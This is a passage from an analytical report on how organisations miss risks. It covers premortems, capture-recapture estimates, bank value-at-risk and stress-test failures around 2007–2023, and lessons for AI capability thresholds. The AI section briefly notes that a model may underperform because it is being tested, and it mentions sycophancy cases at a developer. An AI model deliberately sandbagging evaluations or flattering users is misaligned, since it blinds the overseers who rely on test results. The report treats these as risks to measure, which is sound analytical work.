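Premortems have mixed results when compared with stronger alternatives. *Improving Planning*, a thesis with three experiments, compared them with asking people to imagine the worst case. In an experiment with 72 people, the number of reasons did not differ significantly between the two methods. In another, with 82 people and a more complex plan, the premortem produced more reasons. The thesis also tested actual performance. Teams of army cadets committed fewer fouls in field exercises after a premortem than after the standard military planning check, without taking longer.

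Premortems may be most useful for hazards that somebody already knows about but has not mentioned. Klein describes a military software project in which a previously silent team member said during the premortem that the program would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to bring it up. In the sycophancy and emotional dependence cases at OpenAI, people inside the company also had the relevant knowledge, and a premortem before each release might have brought it out if those people had taken part.

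### Estimating how many hazards are missing

Two teams that work separately can estimate how many hazards they have both missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one team lists 30 hazards and another lists 24, and 18 are on both lists. Together they have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different hazards. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, which is 60%. If it is equally good at finding every hazard, its 24 hazards are 60% of the total, so the total is 40. The general formula is:

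estimated total = (hazards on list A × hazards on list B) ÷ hazards on both lists

Here that gives 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40. The teams have found 36 of them, so about four are missing.

The calculation assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find and that the teams' findings are independent. Both assumptions usually fail in ways that make the estimate too low. Suppose the system has 60 hazards, and neither team would ever think of 20 of them, perhaps because everyone has the same training. The teams will still list 30 and 24, with 18 in common, and the estimate will still be 40. Together the lists contain 36 hazards, so the estimate implies that 4 are missing when 24 are.

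The estimate is also too low when some hazards are merely harder to find. Suppose there are 100 hazards, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. Each team has an 80% chance of finding each easy hazard and a 20% chance of finding each hard one, so on average each lists 50. Their lists will share about 32 easy hazards (50 × 0.8 × 0.8) and two hard ones (50 × 0.2 × 0.2). The formula then gives 50 × 50 ÷ 34, or about 74, instead of the true 100.

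The estimate can also be too high if the teams' methods steer them towards different hazards. The two groups that analysed the London warfarin service listed 72 and 61 risks, with 17 full matches. That gives an estimated total of 258, or 157 if the 11 partial matches are also counted. The groups used different methods, which probably raised the estimate, but they worked from the same incomplete diagram, which lowered it. Neither figure is a reliable count of the clinic's risks, but both show that the roughly 110 distinct risks listed were probably far from a complete set.

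The estimate therefore depends heavily on which entries are counted as matches. In the example with 30 and 24 hazards, reclassifying three of the 18 matches as different hazards would raise the estimate from 40 to 48. The person who compares the lists should decide beforehand what counts as a match, and preferably should not be on either team.

A small overlap between the teams' lists is a good reason to keep looking, but a large one is harder to interpret because the teams may have found nearly everything or may think alike. Thomas reported consistent results from the NRC groups of four or more as a point in STPA's favour, but either explanation could account for that consistency. A manager can reduce the ambiguity by choosing teams with different backgrounds and methods. The teams should also avoid relying on the same AI model. Carlucci and colleagues, who used language models to suggest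 failure scenarios, warn that this help can skew which scenarios people consider, so two teams using the same model could miss the same scenarios.

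## Putting numbers on listed risks: what value-at-risk missed in 2007 and 2008

Once a hazard is on the list, someone has to rate it. Staff at the English cancer centre scored each failure from 1 to 10 and often disagreed. Banks estimate their trading risk as a sum of money every day, and by the next evening they know whether they lost more than that, so they have far more evidence about their ratings than a hospital or an AI developer has. The banks' ratings looked sound for years before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, then failed at several large banks within months.

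### Computing value-at-risk

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss a portfolio is expected to exceed on only a small, stated share of days. A bank with a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. *Backtesting Value-at-Risk Models* (Nieppola, 2009) reports that VaR became the industry standard after J.P. Morgan published its system in 1994. Two years later the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, let banks use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital they needed to absorb trading losses.

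Suppose a trading desk had these results on its last 20 days, in millions of dollars:

+3, −1, +2, 0, −4, +1, +5, −2, +2, −6, +1, +3, −3, 0, +4, −1, +2, −9, +1, +2

The simplest method, historical simulation, uses past results to estimate how much a bank could lose tomorrow. Suppose a trading desk's two worst results over 20 days were losses of $9 million and $6 million. It lost more than $6 million on one day, or 5% of the time, so its 95% VaR is $6 million. A 99% VaR needs at least 100 days of data, and banks typically use between one and five years. Since a bank's holdings keep changing, it calculates what today's holdings would have gained or lost on each past day and ranks those figures instead of its actual results.

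Another method assumes that results follow a bell curve. The standard deviation of the desk's results, which measures how widely they vary, is about $3.4 million. On a bell curve, 1% of results are losses larger than 2.33 standard deviations, so the 99% VaR is about $8 million. Yet the desk lost $9 million on one of only 20 days. Real markets often have "fat tails", meaning that extreme results are more common than a bell curve implies.

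VaR also doesn't measure how bad the worst days are. If the desk had lost $90 million on its worst day instead of $9 million, historical simulation would still give a 95% VaR of $6 million. Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues made the same objection in *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001). An asset with a VaR of $1 million could have a maximum loss of $1.1 million or $100 million.

### Counting exceptions

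Banks check a VaR model by backtesting, which means comparing each day's VaR with that day's profit or loss. A day when the bank loses more than its VaR is called an exception. A year has about 250 trading days, so an accurate 99% VaR should produce about 2.5 exceptions a year.

The number of exceptions depends partly on luck, so it is difficult to set a single pass mark. According to the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), an accurate model will have five or more exceptions in about 11% of years, while a model that covers only 97% of days will average 7.5 but have four or fewer in about 13% of years. The committee therefore divided the results into three zones. Up to four exceptions in 250 days is green and brings no penalty. Five to nine is yellow, and the supervisor usually raises the bank's capital requirement. Ten or more is red, and the model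 is almost certainly faulty. The current rules from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) set the multiplier for a bank's modelled risk at 1.5 in the green zone, 1.7 after five exceptions and 2 after ten or more.

The rule counts exceptions but ignores their size and timing. Ten losses just above the VaR, spread over a year, count the same as ten enormous ones in two weeks. The committee's calculation also assumes that each day is independent of the others, which is least true in a crisis. And the rule doesn't penalize a VaR that is too high. An accurate model has only an 8% chance of going a year without an exception, so several such years in a row suggest the model is wrong. The bank still stays in the green zone.

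### How the banks' figures did

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied five large US banks that reported their daily 99% VaR and trading results to the Federal Reserve, where both researchers worked. The data for most of the banks ran from the early 2000s through the crisis, which the researchers date from June 2007. The table compares the banks' VaR with the loss they actually exceeded on 1% of days.

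| | Before June 2007 | Crisis, three better banks | Crisis, two worse banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of days with an exception | Close to zero at most banks | 2.7% to 4% | 5% and 10% |
| Equivalent in 250 days | Close to zero | 7 to 10 | About 12 and 25 |
| Average VaR as a share of the loss exceeded on 1% of days | About 200% | 40% to 70% | 30% or less |

The banks' VaR figures were too high before the crisis and much too low during it. They were too high partly because the daily results included fees and interest, while VaR covered only changes in the value of the holdings. This mismatch also made exceptions rarer during the crisis, so the true shortfall was probably worse than the table shows.

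Almost all the exceptions fell in the crisis, and they came in clusters, which are harder for a bank to survive than a bad day every few months. But years with almost no exceptions offset the months with many, so over the whole period four of the five banks had an exception rate that was statistically indistinguishable from 1%. Someone who looked only at the total would have concluded that the models worked.

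O'Brien and Szerszen could not name the banks or publish exact dates, and five banks are a small sample. But their result fits an earlier study they cite. It covered six large US banks between 1998 and 2000 and also found cautious VaRs, with a cluster of exceptions after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998.

Tran and Tran's *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis* found more varied results at seven large international banks. The banks overstated their VaR before and after the crisis. During it, some still overstated it, while others had too many exceptions, again in clusters. Tran and Tran blame the banks' choice of models, since simple alternatives easily did better.

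Even an accurate count of exceptions would not have shown which banks were in danger. *Exceptions to the rule*, an article in the trade publication *Risk*, concludes from the crisis that VaR exceptions cannot predict bank failures or distress. Backtesting covers trading losses, but a bank can also fail because of its loans or because other firms stop lending to it.

### Twenty-five standard deviations

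In August 2007, Goldman Sachs's finance chief, David Viniar, said the firm had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". He was explaining losses at a Goldman hedge fund called GEO, which had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year, though people often cite the remark as evidence that the bank's VaR failed.

In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how often large losses would occur if they followed a bell curve. A loss of two standard deviations or more should happen about once in 44 trading days, and one of five or more about once in 14,000 years. An eight-standard-deviation loss should happen less than once in the age of the universe, and a 25-standard-deviation loss about once in 10¹³⁵ years. Commentators at the time had estimated 100,000 years for a 25-standard-deviation loss.

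Dowd and colleagues are too quick to dismiss the objection that real losses have fat tails. They argue that moving the decimal point in their estimates a hundred places would make no practical difference, but on one common fat-tailed curve (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), a loss of 25 standard deviations would occur about once in 300 years. Several such losses on consecutive days would still be practically impossible if the days were independent.

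More likely, the standard deviation was wrong. Suppose a fund's daily results had a standard deviation of 0.2% in the quiet years that its model used. A 5% loss would then be 25 standard deviations. If markets had since become ten times as volatile, the same loss would be only 2.5 standard deviations, which is unlucky but not remarkable.

*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), by the former trader Nassim Taleb, treats extreme losses as evidence about the model. He recalls that at least two partners in Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, called its losses a "10 sigma" (10-standard-deviation) event. Under a bell curve, the probability of such a day is about one in 10²³. Suppose someone had put the odds at a million to one in favor of the bell curve over another model, under which the probability was one in 100,000. After the loss, the odds should be more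 than a trillion to one against the bell curve. By the same reasoning, a reported 25-standard-deviation loss is mostly evidence that the model was wrong.

### Calm years in the data

A VaR based on quiet years will be too low when markets become volatile, and historical simulation is slow to correct it. If a bank uses the last 750 trading days, about three years, its 99% VaR is the eighth-largest loss in that period. Suppose a crisis then brings losses larger than any in the quiet years. The first such loss raises the VaR only to the old seventh-largest loss. The VaR will not exceed the worst loss of the quiet years until the bank has had eight of these days, and by then the bank is well into the yellow zone.

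O'Brien and Szerszen found this kind of delay in the banks' VaRs, which took months to adjust even though trading results swung from day to day. The banks used an average of about three years of history and updated their market data with an average lag of about a month.

UBS, the Swiss bank, based its VaR and stress tests on five years of "relatively positive growth", according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. A longer history would not necessarily have solved the problem. *WARNING: Physics Envy May Be Hazardous To Your Wealth!* (2010) describes a simulated share-trading strategy that lost about 25% in three days of August 2007, a seven-standard-deviation event based on its 2006 volatility. More years of share prices would have done little to explain the loss, because markets change.

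### Losses the models left out

VaR covers only the price movements that staff put into the model. UBS wrote down its holdings by about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, far more than most of its competitors. About half of the loss came from securities that its risk reports had treated as almost riskless.

These were slices of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which bundle mortgage-backed bonds and divide the repayments so that the lower slices take the first losses. UBS sold the lower slices and kept many of the top ones, called super-senior, which paid little interest and were hard to sell. Rating agencies had rated them AAA, the highest grade. UBS held about $50 billion of them when the crisis began.

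The Swiss Federal Banking Commission, which supervised UBS, investigated the bank and reported in *Subprime Crisis* (2008) that staff viewed the super-senior holdings as adding nothing to VaR. Key internal reports therefore omitted the holdings, which had the same effect as leaving the hazard off the list. For most business lines, the bank also had no limit on the amount it could hold. Senior managers saw mortgage positions only after subtracting hedges, some of which covered just the first 2% to 4% of losses.

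UBS also used its spare cash to buy AAA-rated bonds, wrongly believing it could sell them within a month, and had to write them down by almost $2 billion. VaR leaves out funding risk as well. A lender can refuse to renew a short-term loan on a day when prices barely move, and the borrower may then have to sell in a hurry. UBS did not require its trading units to match the length of their borrowing to the time they would need to sell what they bought.

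There had been signs of trouble. Some competitors began reducing their mortgage business in the third quarter of 2006. UBS's own research analysts gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", while managers on the trading side were planning to ask for higher VaR limits. The bank's auditors told a risk committee that AAA-rated CDOs could lose value suddenly, and the supervisor found no evidence that anyone followed up. The committee ordered a detailed review of the investment bank's positions, but the results came after the crisis had begun.

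The super-senior hazard was therefore mainly underestimated, though some warnings also went unheeded. Those warnings were weaker than they look now, since UBS's analysts did not expect AAA-rated securities to suffer. The supervisor also found no evidence that the people who controlled risk had seen the danger and ignored it, and conceded that supervisors had missed it too.

### Many firms selling at once

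In the second week of August 2007, hedge funds that traded shares using mathematical models lost heavily while the wider share and bond markets were fairly quiet. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) proposed that one or more large funds had sold quickly, perhaps to meet demands for cash after losses on mortgages, and that these sales moved the prices of shares that similar funds also held. Those funds would then have cut their positions to limit risk, moving prices further. Much of the movement reversed on 10 August.

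Khandani and Lo called their initial account tentative. They had no access to the funds' holdings and relied on simulated trading and published returns. Later, in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011), they used transaction data to trace the trouble to funds reducing their positions throughout July and early August, followed by a temporary withdrawal of the traders who normally buy when others sell. In its own report, quoted in The New York Times' *The Quants Explain Disaster* (2007), Goldman Sachs also blamed forced selling and thin markets. Goldman had reason to prefer this explanation because it implied that prices would recover, but the quick reversal is hard to explain if the companies themselves had become less valuable.

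To illustrate the feedback, suppose ten funds each hold $1 billion of the same shares and must each keep VaR at or below $20 million. In quiet markets the VaR is 2% of the holding, so every fund is at its limit. A small shock raises the VaR to 2.5%, and each fund has to cut its holding to $800 million to get back within the limit. One fund selling $200 million might push the price down by 0.3%, but if all ten sell $2 billion at once, the price might fall by 3%. Each fund then loses at least $24 million on the shares it has kept, which is more than its VaR. The loss raises the measured risk again and forces another round of sales.

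A careful fund could put "other funds may sell the same shares" in its risk register, but it could not rate the risk, because it does not know what the others hold or what limits they follow. Its price history may also contain no day on which they all sold. Nor can it control the risk alone, since selling early protects it but may start the fall in prices. Only someone who can see all ten portfolios, such as a regulator, could estimate the risk.

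Publishing the information might not solve the problem. Daníelsson and colleagues argued that a regulator who knew the banks' combined positions could set more sensible capital requirements or lend to the market early in a crisis. But giving every bank the same information could make them act even more alike. And a bank that understood the danger would still have little reason to bear the cost of reducing it for everyone else.

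The evidence for feedback through banks' own VaR limits is weaker than the evidence from the hedge funds. O'Brien and Szerszen found that the five banks' VaRs rose together over months during the crisis, which seems too slow to drive sudden selling. Daníelsson and colleagues argue that VaR rules can cause a crash, but they rely largely on simulated markets. Their historical examples of firms selling together are more concrete. In one, the dollar fell from 131 to 112 yen in two days in October 1998 as banks and funds abandoned the same popular trade.

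### Replies in defence of VaR

Losses should exceed a 99% VaR on about 1% of days, but in the crisis the five US banks' losses exceeded theirs on 2.7% to 10% of days. Defenders say that VaR was only meant for ordinary days, and Nieppola, citing a standard textbook, notes that it measures losses under normal market conditions. That is a fair reply to anyone who expected VaR to give the size of the worst loss, but it doesn't answer the criticism that losses exceeded VaR too often. Regulators had also used VaR since the 1990s to set capital for trading losses, and banks need that capital most when markets are not normal.

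Others blame the models the banks chose. GARCH models, which were already well known, forecast tomorrow's volatility by giving the most weight to recent days. O'Brien and Szerszen built VaRs from GARCH models and each bank's past trading results, and these had no clusters of exceptions during the crisis. They did much better than the banks' own figures at the two worst banks, but they still had too many exceptions and overreacted after single large losses. Versions that allowed for fat tails helped only moderately, although Tran and Tran found that one captured extreme losses reasonably well. A GARCH model based on a bank's total results cannot show which holdings are dangerous, so a risk manager could not use it to decide what to sell.

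A VaR measure that responded faster could have made the selling worse, even if it was more accurate for each bank. If every bank's measure had risen within days instead of months, all of them might have reached their limits in the same week.

Some economists had warned of all this well before 2007. In *The Emperor has no Clothes*, a version of which circulated in 2000, Daníelsson (2001) argued that statistics from stable times give little guidance in a crisis, because traders' own behaviour changes the market. During a public consultation in 2001, Daníelsson and colleagues warned the Basel Committee directly that firms with similar models would sell together. They described this in enough detail for a supervisor to have looked for common positions.

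So most firms had not listed the feedback hazard, and the regulators did not heed the warning about it. But the warning did not include a date or mention mortgages, and Khandani and Lo point out that no academic work forecast in time when or how a shock would come. Daníelsson and colleagues also criticised many other parts of the proposals, including the rules for losses from fraud and technical failures. The committee had to choose which criticisms to act on without knowing which would matter.

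### What regulators changed

In 2009 the Basel Committee added "stressed VaR", which banks calculate from a period of market stress, so that capital requirements would no longer depend entirely on data from quiet years. It also stopped banks from using their own models for most mortgage-backed and similar securities in their trading portfolios. The committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) acknowledges that the rules still gave banks an incentive to take risks with less than a 1% chance of a loss. The rules also assumed that a bank could sell or hedge everything within ten days without moving prices, an assumption that failed when many banks held similar positions.

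In January 2016 the Basel Committee replaced VaR with expected shortfall for setting capital. A committee summary defines expected shortfall as the average of all losses beyond the VaR. In the trading desk example, the 95% expected shortfall is $9 million, and it would have been $90 million if the desk had lost $90 million on its worst day. The committee also replaced the ten-day assumption with longer periods for assets that are harder to sell.

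Expected shortfall still depends on the data. O'Brien and Szerszen's estimates of it were close to the average loss beyond VaR before the crisis but too low during it. The rules still assess each bank separately. Longer selling periods and more capital should make forced sales less likely, but no bank has to calculate what happens when the others sell too.

Regulators have also been slow to put the 2016 rules into force. The committee moved the planned start from January 2019 to January 2022. The US proposal had no deadline in May 2026 (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). In December the European Commission had still not settled its version (Wilkes, 2026, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*).

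Many banks may stop using their own models to calculate capital requirements. UBS and the Bank of Montreal, already under the new rules, chose the regulators' standard formula (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). Wilkes (2026) reports in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* that planned changes to the rules should lead to only a small increase in the use of internal models. A common formula prevents banks from choosing a model that understates their risk, but by Daníelsson and colleagues' reasoning, it could also push them to hold the same assets and react in the same way.

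### What carries over to AI thresholds

AI developers' capability thresholds resemble VaR limits in that staff compare a measurement with a preset level and act when the measurement crosses it. Developers could therefore easily repeat some of the banks' mistakes. Scheduling tests by the pace of past progress is similar to the banks' reliance on data from quiet years. The UK's AI Security Institute underestimated the growth of cyber abilities in much the same way.

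UBS's reports filtered holdings by rating, so the faulty rating of its super-senior securities also hid how much of them it held. The supervisor thought a simple limit on UBS's holdings would have compensated for the error. An AI developer could avoid hiding exposure in this way by reporting it separately from risk. For each model, managers would see how many agents are running, which systems they can reach and how many customers depend on them, even when every test result is below the threshold.

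Developers could also copy backtesting. Before testing a new model, staff could write down, for each test, a score they are 95% sure it will not exceed. Across 40 tests, they should be wrong about twice. If they are wrong eight times, their understanding of the model is out of date, and they should be less confident about abilities they have not tested. A model's scores tend to rise and fall together, so 40 tests of a single release are weaker evidence than 40 independent tests would be. But the exercise takes little work, and it would give outsiders a record to check.

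This would test forecasts of ability but not of harm, which developers cannot check the way banks check VaR. A bank can compare its VaR with actual losses on about 250 trading days a year, and most errors cost it little. A developer releases a few models a year and has no record of catastrophes to compare with its estimates. A capability threshold also states no probability, so counting exceptions could not show that it was set too high.

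Frontier AI also has no close equivalent to bank capital. A bank that underestimates a loss can often cover it with capital, but a developer cannot recall model weights once people have downloaded them. And a model may underperform because it is being tested, whereas measuring a portfolio does not change how it behaves.

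## Imagining the unlisted: scenarios and stress tests

Banks use VaR to estimate losses on ordinary days, mostly from past prices. To estimate losses in an extraordinary year, they use stress tests, in which staff assume a particular shock and calculate the damage without first estimating its likelihood. AI developers do something similar when they describe how a model could contribute to a catastrophe. In both fields, the result depends on which scenarios people think of and which ones they are willing to show their managers.

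### One bank, tested both ways

Suppose a bank has $10 billion in cash, $40 billion in long-term government bonds and $50 billion in loans. It owes its depositors $92 billion. The remaining $8 billion is its capital, which absorbs losses.

In a stress test, staff choose the shock and work out the result. They might assume a recession in which the bank loses 5% of its loans, or $2.5 billion, while the central bank cuts interest rates by two percentage points. Lower rates make existing bonds more valuable, because they pay more than new ones. The bank's bonds might gain about 6% for each percentage point cut, for a total of $4.8 billion. The bank would then end the recession with $10.3 billion of capital, more than it had at the start.

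In a reverse stress test, staff assume the bank has failed and ask what could have caused it. Loan losses alone would wipe out the $8 billion only if they reached 16%, which looks remote. But a rise in interest rates of about 3.3 percentage points would also wipe it out, by cutting the value of the bonds by 20%. A two-point rise combined with loan losses of 6.4% would do the same, costing $4.8 billion on the bonds and $3.2 billion on the loans.

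Accounting rules often let a bank ignore a fall in the price of bonds that it means to hold until they are repaid. So staff also have to ask what would force the bank to sell them. It would have to sell if depositors withdrew more than its $10 billion of cash, which is about 11% of deposits. The full scenario is a rise in interest rates followed by a bank run, which the recession test did not reveal.

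A reverse stress test is like a premortem with numbers, but it still depends on somebody checking the bonds. A team that considered government bonds safe might stop at the 16% loan loss and conclude that the bank could survive almost anything.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created to support the US mortgage market, held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans in 2008. A 1992 law gave them a new supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, and told it to base their capital requirements on a stress test. The test took effect in 2002, and both companies reported more capital than it required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government took them over as insolvent, and the Treasury eventually put $187.5 billion into them.

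OFHEO's stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac included falling house prices, the hazard that ruined the companies, but the scenario was too mild, as *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) shows. The law told OFHEO to look for the worst regional mortgage losses on record, and staff found them in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in the early 1980s. The scenario therefore copied the later path of house prices there, an 11% fall. After 2006, prices fell by 18% nationally. The scenario also had prices rising slightly for the first two and a half years, when new loans are at increasing risk of default.

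OFHEO never updated its formula for predicting defaults from house prices, which was based on mortgages made between 1979 and 1997. Actual defaults in the crisis were four to five times the forecast. Frame and colleagues rebuilt the model, re-estimating it every quarter and adding information that lenders already used, such as credit scores. The rebuilt model showed a shortage of capital by the second quarter of 2007, more than a year before the takeover. When they also put in the actual fall in house prices, the shortage appeared in late 2006, but that date depends partly on hindsight, since nobody in 2006 knew how far prices would fall. The 2007 date is a fairer criticism, because OFHEO could have re-estimated its model with data available at the time.

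The test also assumed that the companies would take on no new loans. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so tests run in earlier years could not include them. Congress's audit office had advised against forecasting new business because the assumptions would be speculative, but assuming no new business was also speculative, and less realistic. An AI developer makes the same kind of assumption if it assesses a model only for the customers and tools the model has at release, though most of the use will come later.

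OFHEO had reasons for leaving the test unchanged. The law required that anyone with the data could reproduce it, so the agency published every equation, and any change required another public consultation. Changing the test would also have meant a fight with two companies that had a lot of influence over the agency's budget. Frame and colleagues argue that full disclosure turned the test into a compliance exercise and let the companies take risks that the test captured poorly. They don't conclude that supervisors should always assume the worst, since a scenario extreme enough to ensure the companies never failed might cost more than it saved.

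### Why banks chose mild shocks

Banks' own tests did little better. In *Why banks failed the stress test*, Andrew Haldane (2009), then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, blamed short memories, hidden links between firms and poor incentives. He gives figures for the effect of short memories. British regulators required banks to simulate a once-in-25-years shock. In 2007, the worst year in the previous 25 had seen the economy shrink by 1.4%, but over the whole record back to 1857, such a shock averaged 3.8%. Staff who followed the rule using recent data would have tested for less than half the usual severity.

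Haldane recalls a seminar before the crisis at which officials asked bankers why their scenarios were so modest. One replied that nobody had any reason to run a severe test and show it to management. If a severe shock came, the staff would lose their bonuses and possibly their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway. One banker's remark cannot show how common this attitude was, but the other bankers in the room did not contradict it, and governments did rescue the banks. Some banks later said that they would need months to run a new test of a severe recession, which suggests that they were not using such tests to run the business.

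Haldane recommended that the authorities write the scenarios, partly because they should be less likely to forget past disasters. OFHEO is a counterexample, since it was a public body that followed a law in setting its scenario. Haldane concedes that the tests officials required had relied too heavily on the calm decade before the crisis.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023 in much the same way as the example bank in the reverse stress test. Interest rates had risen, its bonds had lost value, and its depositors, many of them technology start-ups, withdrew their money.

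According to the Federal Reserve's review, quoted in RegReport's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), Silicon Valley Bank failed its own liquidity stress tests, which check whether a bank has enough cash to survive a run. It also protected itself against falling interest rates while removing its hedges against rising ones. In both areas, it changed its assumptions to lower the measured risk instead of dealing with the risk itself.

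The supervisors' scenarios would not have helped. The Fed's 2022 stress test left out a rapid rise in interest rates (CU Times, 2023). Recession scenarios naturally omit this risk because central banks usually cut rates in a recession. Silicon Valley Bank was not in the 2022 test anyway, since a 2018 law had exempted mid-sized banks from annual testing.

Yet the Fed's staff knew about the hazard. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* records that an internal risk council was making interest-rate risk a watch area for 2022. According to Kitco (2023), supervisors discussed reviewing that risk at Silicon Valley Bank during the year, then postponed the review until the third quarter of 2023. In November 2022 they told the bank to fix its interest-rate modelling. The Federal Reserve's list of supervisory findings still open when the bank failed has 31 entries. Six concern liquidity, many others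 concern computer systems and passwords, and only the November finding concerns interest rates.

A better scenario may not have added much. Kupiec (2023) told a Senate committee that the bank's condition was obvious from its routine reports, without any stress test. Steven Kelly, a researcher at Yale, also told CU Times that a stress test might have been the wrong tool, because the problem lay in the bank's whole business model. A public test with rising interest rates might still have forced an earlier decision, since it is harder to postpone acting on a failed test than on one finding among 31.

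In 2024 the Fed added exploratory scenarios to test for interest-rate risk. JD Supra's *Stress Test Results Keep Risk Management Capabilities in Focus* reports that the more severe one cut large banks' capital ratios by 2.7 percentage points, almost as much as the 2.8 points in the main scenario. The Fed had therefore been omitting a kind of shock about as damaging as the one it was testing. It added the scenarios a year after a bank had failed from interest-rate risk, and hazards tend to be added to risk registers in the same way, after they have caused harm.

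### The US tests of 2009

The best-known success of stress testing is the test of the 19 largest US banking organisations that the Treasury announced in February 2009, when the financial system was close to collapse. Frame and colleagues report that people widely saw the test as credible and that it reduced uncertainty about the banks' strength. The Fed then made such tests a regular part of supervision.

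Supervisors applied common scenarios and published the results, while the Treasury offered capital to any bank that fell short and could not raise money privately. Frame and colleagues call this offer critical to the stress tests' success. Without it, announcing that a bank lacked capital might have started a run on that bank, and supervisors would have had a strong motive to find that every bank was sound.

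All 19 organisations got the same treatment at the same time, so comparing them cannot show how much each part contributed. OFHEO's test does show that publication is not enough. OFHEO published its whole method, and prominent economists read it and put the companies' risk of insolvency at "effectively zero". The 2009 scenarios mattered because they made the banks' figures comparable, but they did not uncover a new hazard. Investors already knew that banks were losing money on mortgages and wanted to know how much and who would pay.

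### Have reverse stress tests found new risks?

Haldane and Britain's financial regulator were already recommending reverse stress tests in 2009, but there is still little evidence that they reveal unlisted hazards. In the largest recent exercise, in 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) told 110 banks to assume that their main capital ratio had fallen by at least three percentage points and to devise a geopolitical crisis that would cause it. That loss is large but well short of ruin, and the ECB had already chosen the kind of crisis.

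In the ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), the triggers that banks chose most often were all familiar from the news. They included military conflict, broken supply chains, sanctions, political instability and cyberattacks, and about a quarter of the banks named a conflict in the Middle East. An individual bank may have discovered something it had never considered, but this can't be seen in the published results, which are totals. Checking for it would require comparing each bank's risk register before and after the exercise.

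The exercise exposed weaknesses in how banks model and plan for a crisis. Several projected a large loss of capital but almost no strain on their cash, even though depositors often leave a bank that is losing money. The ECB could sometimes see no clear connection between a bank's scenario and the loans most exposed to it. Some banks reached the target only under extremely severe shocks, which could mean either that they were very safe or that their models barely responded to them. The same ambiguity would arise if an AI developer's staff could not construct any plausible route to disaster.

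The most useful finding came from comparing the banks' plans. In a crisis, 59% planned to suspend or cut dividends, 50% to reduce or stop new lending and 40% to sell assets. Each plan looked reasonable, but the ECB pointed out that such actions may work less well if many banks take them at once. The hedge funds that sold the same shares in August 2007 had the same problem. No bank could have learned this from its own scenario, but the ECB could see it in advance because it had all 110 plans.

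### Scenario exercises about AI

AI has no equivalent of the ECB's exercise. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) mentions several one-off efforts, including simulation games about competition between AI developers and written forecasts such as *AI 2027*. In a 2024 RAND study, teams played terrorists planning a biological attack, and having a language model made little difference to how viable their plans were. Today's models are far more capable, so the result is weak evidence about present risk, but a government could repeat the exercise with each generation of models. Developers also write short scenarios tracing how a capability could lead to severe harm, and test models against them. *Dark Speculation* notes that such tests are limited by what the evaluators imagine, and describes most scenario work on AI as undeveloped and not yet part of any institution's routine.

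One proposal is a routine modelled on terrorism insurance. The US Treasury asks insurers to estimate what they would lose in attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday and spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium on a light wind. Insurers estimate the claims they would probably face for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

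For AI, one group would write scenarios in similar detail. A separate group with experience in pricing insurance would estimate how often each kind of event might occur and how much it would cost. The organiser would combine these estimates with losses from real events, publish the result and start again with a new scenario. The basic sum is:

expected annual loss = expected number of disasters per year × average loss per disaster

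Suppose the second group puts an AI-assisted attack on a power grid at one chance in 200 per year and the loss at $20 billion, for an expected loss of $100 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who writes no scenarios but has some chance of allowing for the danger anyway. If that chance is 30%, the analyst will on average count only $30 million and underestimate the risk by $70 million.

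The mathematics does not prove that the method works, because the model measures the analyst's error against the scenario team's own estimate and assumes that the analyst cannot produce a better one. It also assumes that the second group's errors about losses average zero. If the true frequency were one in 2,000, the expected loss would be $10 million, and the analyst's guess of $30 million would be closer. Without any such attacks to count, nobody could tell which figure was right.

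The insurance precedent also covers only part of the proposal, because insurers in the Treasury's exercise mainly estimate losses, not probabilities. A detailed scenario makes the loss easier to estimate, since insurers know which buildings stand near that corner, but it makes the probability harder to estimate. The chance of that exact bomb on that exact Tuesday is practically zero, so the group has to decide how many similar attacks the scenario represents, and a different answer could change the estimate a hundredfold.

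Separating the writers from the estimators is still a good idea, because writers have a reason to make a story vivid, and a vivid story can seem more likely than it is. Independent estimators can judge a horrifying scenario almost impossible. Carpenter and colleagues have not tried the procedure, and argue that using it is the best way to find out whether it has value.

### Where scenario writers have the same blind spots

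A scenario can connect two entries that a register lists separately, such as rising interest rates and departing depositors, and show that together they are worse than either rating suggests. It can also reveal where somebody could intervene. In one of the AI scenarios in *Dark Speculation*, a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent, gets into a laboratory and spreads the poison on the New York subway. The scenario suggests monitoring for suspicious requests and watching laboratory supplies, and both could also stop different attacks.

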